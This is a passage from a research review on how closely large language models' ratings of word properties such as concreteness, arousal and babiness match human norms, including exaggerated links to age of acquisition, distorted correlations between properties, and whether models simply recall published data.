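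The model matched the patients on made-up words that do sound like the right one. This fits the researchers' account less well, because the theory also places these errors in the second stage, but they had made no firm prediction for them. Low correlations could also arise if patients made some errors too rarely to give a stable rate for each picture.

Llama 3.2 1B uses information about sound when it rhymes, so the claim that such models lack sound processing entirely is also too strong. The two findings are still compatible, because a model can encode that *cat* rhymes with *mat* and use this when asked for a rhyme, without *mat* competing with *cat* when the model names a picture.

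## Ratings of single words

Word ratings describe each entry in the lexicon with a set of numbers, such as the concreteness of *banana*, the arousal of *party* or the socialness of *friend*. **Concreteness** is how directly people can experience what the word refers to through the senses, **arousal** is how intense an emotion the word provokes, and **socialness** is how much its meaning concerns people, their roles or their interactions.

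These properties are correlated. For example, words that are easy to picture are usually concrete. *The Influence of Social Word Features on Early Word Learning* reports that more social words tend to be less concrete, and that socialness correlates only weakly with arousal (below .25). *Clustering, hierarchical organization, and the topography of abstract and concrete nouns* reduced 12 ratings to three underlying factors, one of which combined emotion, morality, social content and thought. Such correlations are a kind of structure that a model could fail to reproduce even if it rated most words correctly on every scale.

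### Twenty-one properties of 695 words

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) had four models rate 695 English words that children learn early. The models were GPT-4o (version 2024-05-13), GPT-4o mini (2024-07-18), and Llama 3.1 Instruct with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters. All four are well behind today's best models. The human ratings used for comparison came from earlier studies of adults.

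The researchers told the model that it was a native English speaker, then gave it nearly the same instructions as in the original human study. For babiness, for example, they asked how much it associated each word with babies, from 1 to 10. The model could also mark a word as unfamiliar. The prompt then listed all 695 words together. The researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.6, shuffling the list each time, and averaged the ratings.

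They compared how people and models ranked the words and how their ratings were spread over the scale. They then grouped the properties by how well the models matched people.

| Match with people | Properties |
|---|---|
| Closest, in all four models | Concreteness, imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind), and how easily an adult's or a child's body can interact with the thing |
| Fairly close | Socialness, babiness, pleasantness and touch, among others |
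| Poorest, in at least two models | Iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning), arousal, dominance (feeling in control), sensations inside the body, and actions of the foot or leg, head, mouth and torso |

In every model, the correlations with human ratings were above .82 for the properties in the top row and below .45 for arousal.

People rated *in* and *more* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, while the models gave all such function words low ratings. The high figure for concreteness may therefore come partly from separating nouns from function words, which is easy. Averaged over properties, the correlations for function words were .13 lower than those for nouns and .21 lower than those for verbs and adjectives.

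Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that the models did badly on iconicity because they have never pronounced a word. But people don't agree closely with each other on iconicity either. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) reports that two sets of human ratings correlated at only .48 to .55, while GPT-4's ratings correlated at .63 with the larger set.

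Trott gave GPT-4 one item at a time, at a temperature of 0. Most of the properties in the table come from *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), which contains ratings for 5,553 words. Trott used 379 ambiguous words from this set, with a hint about the intended meaning, as in *bow (ribbon)* and *bow (ship)*. The iconicity ratings are from a separate collection.

| Property | Correlation of GPT-4 with people |
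|---|---|
| Concreteness | .81 |
| Pleasantness | .76 |
| Imageability | .74 |
| Age at which people learned the word | .72 |
| Familiarity | .71 |
| Size | .69 |
| Arousal | .66 |
| Iconicity | .59 |
| Association with men or women | .47 |
| Dominance | .39 |

Concreteness again ranks highest, but arousal does much better than in the study of early words. One reason may be the direction of the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, point out that the raters behind the arousal norms Hagihara and Miyazawa used were told that 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, and that the published ratings reverse this. A model that did not follow the unusual direction would give poor ratings even if it had learned which words people find exciting.

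### Exaggerated links with early learning

Hagihara and Miyazawa also tested whether the models' ratings predict when children learn a word. They used a database of parents' reports to estimate the age at which half of children say each word, then correlated this age with each rating. A negative correlation means that children learn higher-rated words earlier.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
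| Babiness | −.29 | −.52 |
| Pleasantness | .18 | .30 |
| Arousal | −.03 | −.25 |
| Concreteness | −.29 | −.24 |

GPT-4o's ratings exaggerate the first three links. For arousal, GPT-4o mini's correlation was .25, the same size as GPT-4o's but with the opposite sign, as would be expected if one of the two models had applied the scale in reverse.

Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (−.21) slightly understated the link between concreteness and early learning. A press release about the study, Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, could give the impression that models exaggerated this link, because it uses the link as an example and then adds that some models exaggerate such links.

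To measure exaggeration across all 21 properties, the researchers fitted a line for each model, predicting the human correlations with age from the model's correlations. A slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration on average, and they interpreted lower slopes as exaggeration. The slopes were reliably below 1 for the two GPT models but not for the two Llama models.

GPT-4o's slope of .59 might suggest that its links are 1.7 times too strong. But a slope also falls when two sets of numbers simply disagree, because

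slope = correlation × (spread of the human values / spread of the model's values).

Dividing each correlation by the slope gives the relative spread of the model's values, which measures exaggeration alone.

| | Slope | Correlation between the two sets | Spread of the model's values relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .59 | .71 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | .53 | .66 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | .78 | .73 | 0.94 |
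| Llama 3.1 70B | .88 | .83 | 0.94 |

Overall, the GPT models' links with age are about 20 to 25% too strong, while the Llama models' links are not too strong. Individual links such as babiness are much further off than the overall figure.

Hagihara and Miyazawa also mention that the human ratings may be noisier than the models'. As with the priming data, noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of −.52 to −.29, the human babiness ratings would need a reliability of only about .31. According to the published version of *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, most ratings reach a reliability above .9 with 10 to 15 participants. At .9, the correlation would fall only to −.49, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap. GPT-4o may instead have judged babiness partly by how early children learn a word.

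Putting all the words in one prompt could also have affected the ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate query for each word, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Shuffling the list prevents the same neighbours from influencing a word every time, but each rating still depends on a list of hundreds of other words.

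### Accurate ratings with the wrong structure

A model's ratings can match people's closely and still distort the relations between properties. In an invented example, people and a model rate four words from 1 to 7.

| Word | Pleasantness, people | Pleasantness, model | Babiness, people | Babiness, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tax | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| diaper | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| holiday | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
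| teddy | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Every rating by the model is within one point of the human rating, and the model's ratings correlate with people's at .89 for both pleasantness and babiness. The correlation between pleasantness and babiness is 0 in the human ratings but .80 in the model's.

The model's errors are small but systematic. It rates babyish words as slightly too pleasant and pleasant words as slightly too babyish. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), GPT-4o exaggerated the difference in concreteness between *bicycle* and *bid*, rating them 7 and 2.96, while people rated them 6.81 and 3.42. Stretching every difference by the same proportion would leave all of a model's correlations unchanged, so stretching alone would not explain the errors in pleasantness and babyishness.

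When two properties are unrelated among people and the model's ratings of each have a correlation of *r* with the human ones, the strongest false correlation that can appear between them is

2*r*√(1 − *r*²),

provided *r* is at least .71. At .82, the level that all four models exceeded for concreteness, the limit is .94. Even at .95, it is .59. High correlations for single properties therefore guarantee little about the relations between them.

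Real models do distort these relations. Trott correlated all nine Glasgow properties with one another, once using human ratings and once using GPT-4's. The two sets of 36 correlations correlated at .65, so GPT-4 reproduced part of the human structure. But people tended to rate more arousing words as more pleasant (.31), while GPT-4 tended to rate them as slightly less pleasant (−.16). Size and dominance were almost unrelated in the human ratings (.09) but clearly related in GPT-4's (.38).

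Newer models also make errors that are connected across properties. Kriegmair and Wulff collected ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 scales from ten open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 27B. They divided the variation in the ratings into four parts:

rating = overall average + what the models share about the word + the model's general tendency to rate high or low + the model's own view of that word + noise,

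where the overall average is a constant and the other four terms vary. The model's own view of particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. It ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with men or women, with arousal second highest at 22.6%.

Kriegmair and Wulff then tried to predict these individual tendencies on one scale from those on the other 13. A model's own tendencies on the other scales predicted them between 1.7 and 3.4 times as well as other models' tendencies did. Errors connected in this way can create false correlations between properties, as in the example with *teddy* and *tax*. But the test compares models with each other, not with people, so it does not show which correlations are false.

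These models' ratings correlated with human norms at .48 to .67 on average. Many earlier correlations were higher, but they were based on much smaller vocabularies and different scales, so the difference does not mean that newer models are worse at rating words.

### Whether models recall published norms

All these human ratings were on the internet before most of the models were trained. A model could therefore repeat a memorized rating, such as 6.81 for the concreteness of *bicycle*, without judging the word. High agreement with people would then not be evidence about the model's lexicon.

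Models remember some psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models had substantial knowledge of the questions and scoring rules of four widely used questionnaires. But a table of ratings for thousands of words may appear in only a few places, unlike the wording of a popular questionnaire.

One solution is to use human ratings that the model cannot have seen. Trott used iconicity norms published after GPT-4 was trained, and GPT-4's ratings agreed with the average human rating at least as well as a typical participant's did. Some of the words also appeared in older iconicity norms, but Trott found that this overlap could not explain the agreement.

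Green, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, collected ratings of the age at which people could first read and write each of 11,074 words. GPT-4o's estimates correlated strongly with these ratings. The researchers tested the model before releasing the ratings, so it could not have recalled them, but it could have recalled older norms, public since 2012, for the age at which people first understood the same words. The new ratings correlate well with the old norms. The researchers also rejected participants whose answers correlated below .25 with the old norms, which pushed the new ratings closer to them.

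The most direct test of whether the models were recalling published data comes from three experiments in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (Kello, Bruna and Thao, 2025). They tested GPT-3.5 (version 0613), GPT-4 (0613), GPT-4o (2024-08-06) and a Gemini model, which the paper labels 2.0 in the text and 1.5 in the tables.

In the first experiment, the models rated 390 words on 11 properties. The average of ten ratings came close to the human average, and for GPT-4o the correlation between the two was above .9 on nearly half the properties. The prompt invited decimals, but the models gave almost entirely whole or half points, while the published human averages have more decimal places. This difference rules out exact recall of the averages, but a model with an approximate memory of 6.81 might also output 7.

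The second experiment varied which words appeared together in a list. In one condition, the models saw the same lists as the human participants. In the other, the researchers grouped words with similar human ratings for vision or for actions of the mouth, and added the highest-rated words as reference points. The average correlation with human ratings rose from .35 to .61 for vision and from .46 to .59 for the mouth. Kello and colleagues argue that neighbouring words should not help a model look up stored numbers, but could help it use the scale.

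However, part of the improvement comes from the design. Because the researchers grouped the words by their human ratings, a model would match people better just by giving similar ratings to all the words in a list. The result shows that the ratings depend on context, which counts against simple recall, but it does not show that the sorted lists improved the models' judgement of each word.

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many milliseconds people take to begin reading a word aloud. Their estimates explained only 10 to 15% of the variation in human times, while four simple predictors, including word length and frequency, explained 34%. The models gave too much weight to length and almost none to a word's first sound, which affects how soon a microphone detects the voice. Psychologists have published such response times for decades, so a model that relied on recall should have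 estimated them at least as well as it estimated ratings. The poor estimates are therefore also evidence against recall, though a model could have memorised tables of ratings and not tables of times.

A cleaner test would use a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3.1 32B, one of the ten in Kriegmair and Wulff's study. Researchers could search the data for the norms, then compare the model's accuracy on words with and without published ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* estimates that a participant gives about 1,000 ratings an hour, so collecting ten ratings each for 1,000 previously unrated words would take about ten hours of participants' time.

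The distorted relations between properties are further evidence against recall. If GPT-4 had recalled the Glasgow norms exactly, its ratings would have had the same correlations between properties as people's. If it had recalled them with random errors, the correlations would have been weaker but had the same signs. Neither kind of recall would reverse the correlation between arousal and pleasantness or make the one between size and dominance four times as strong. GPT-4 may have recalled some of the ratings, but it must have produced many in another way.
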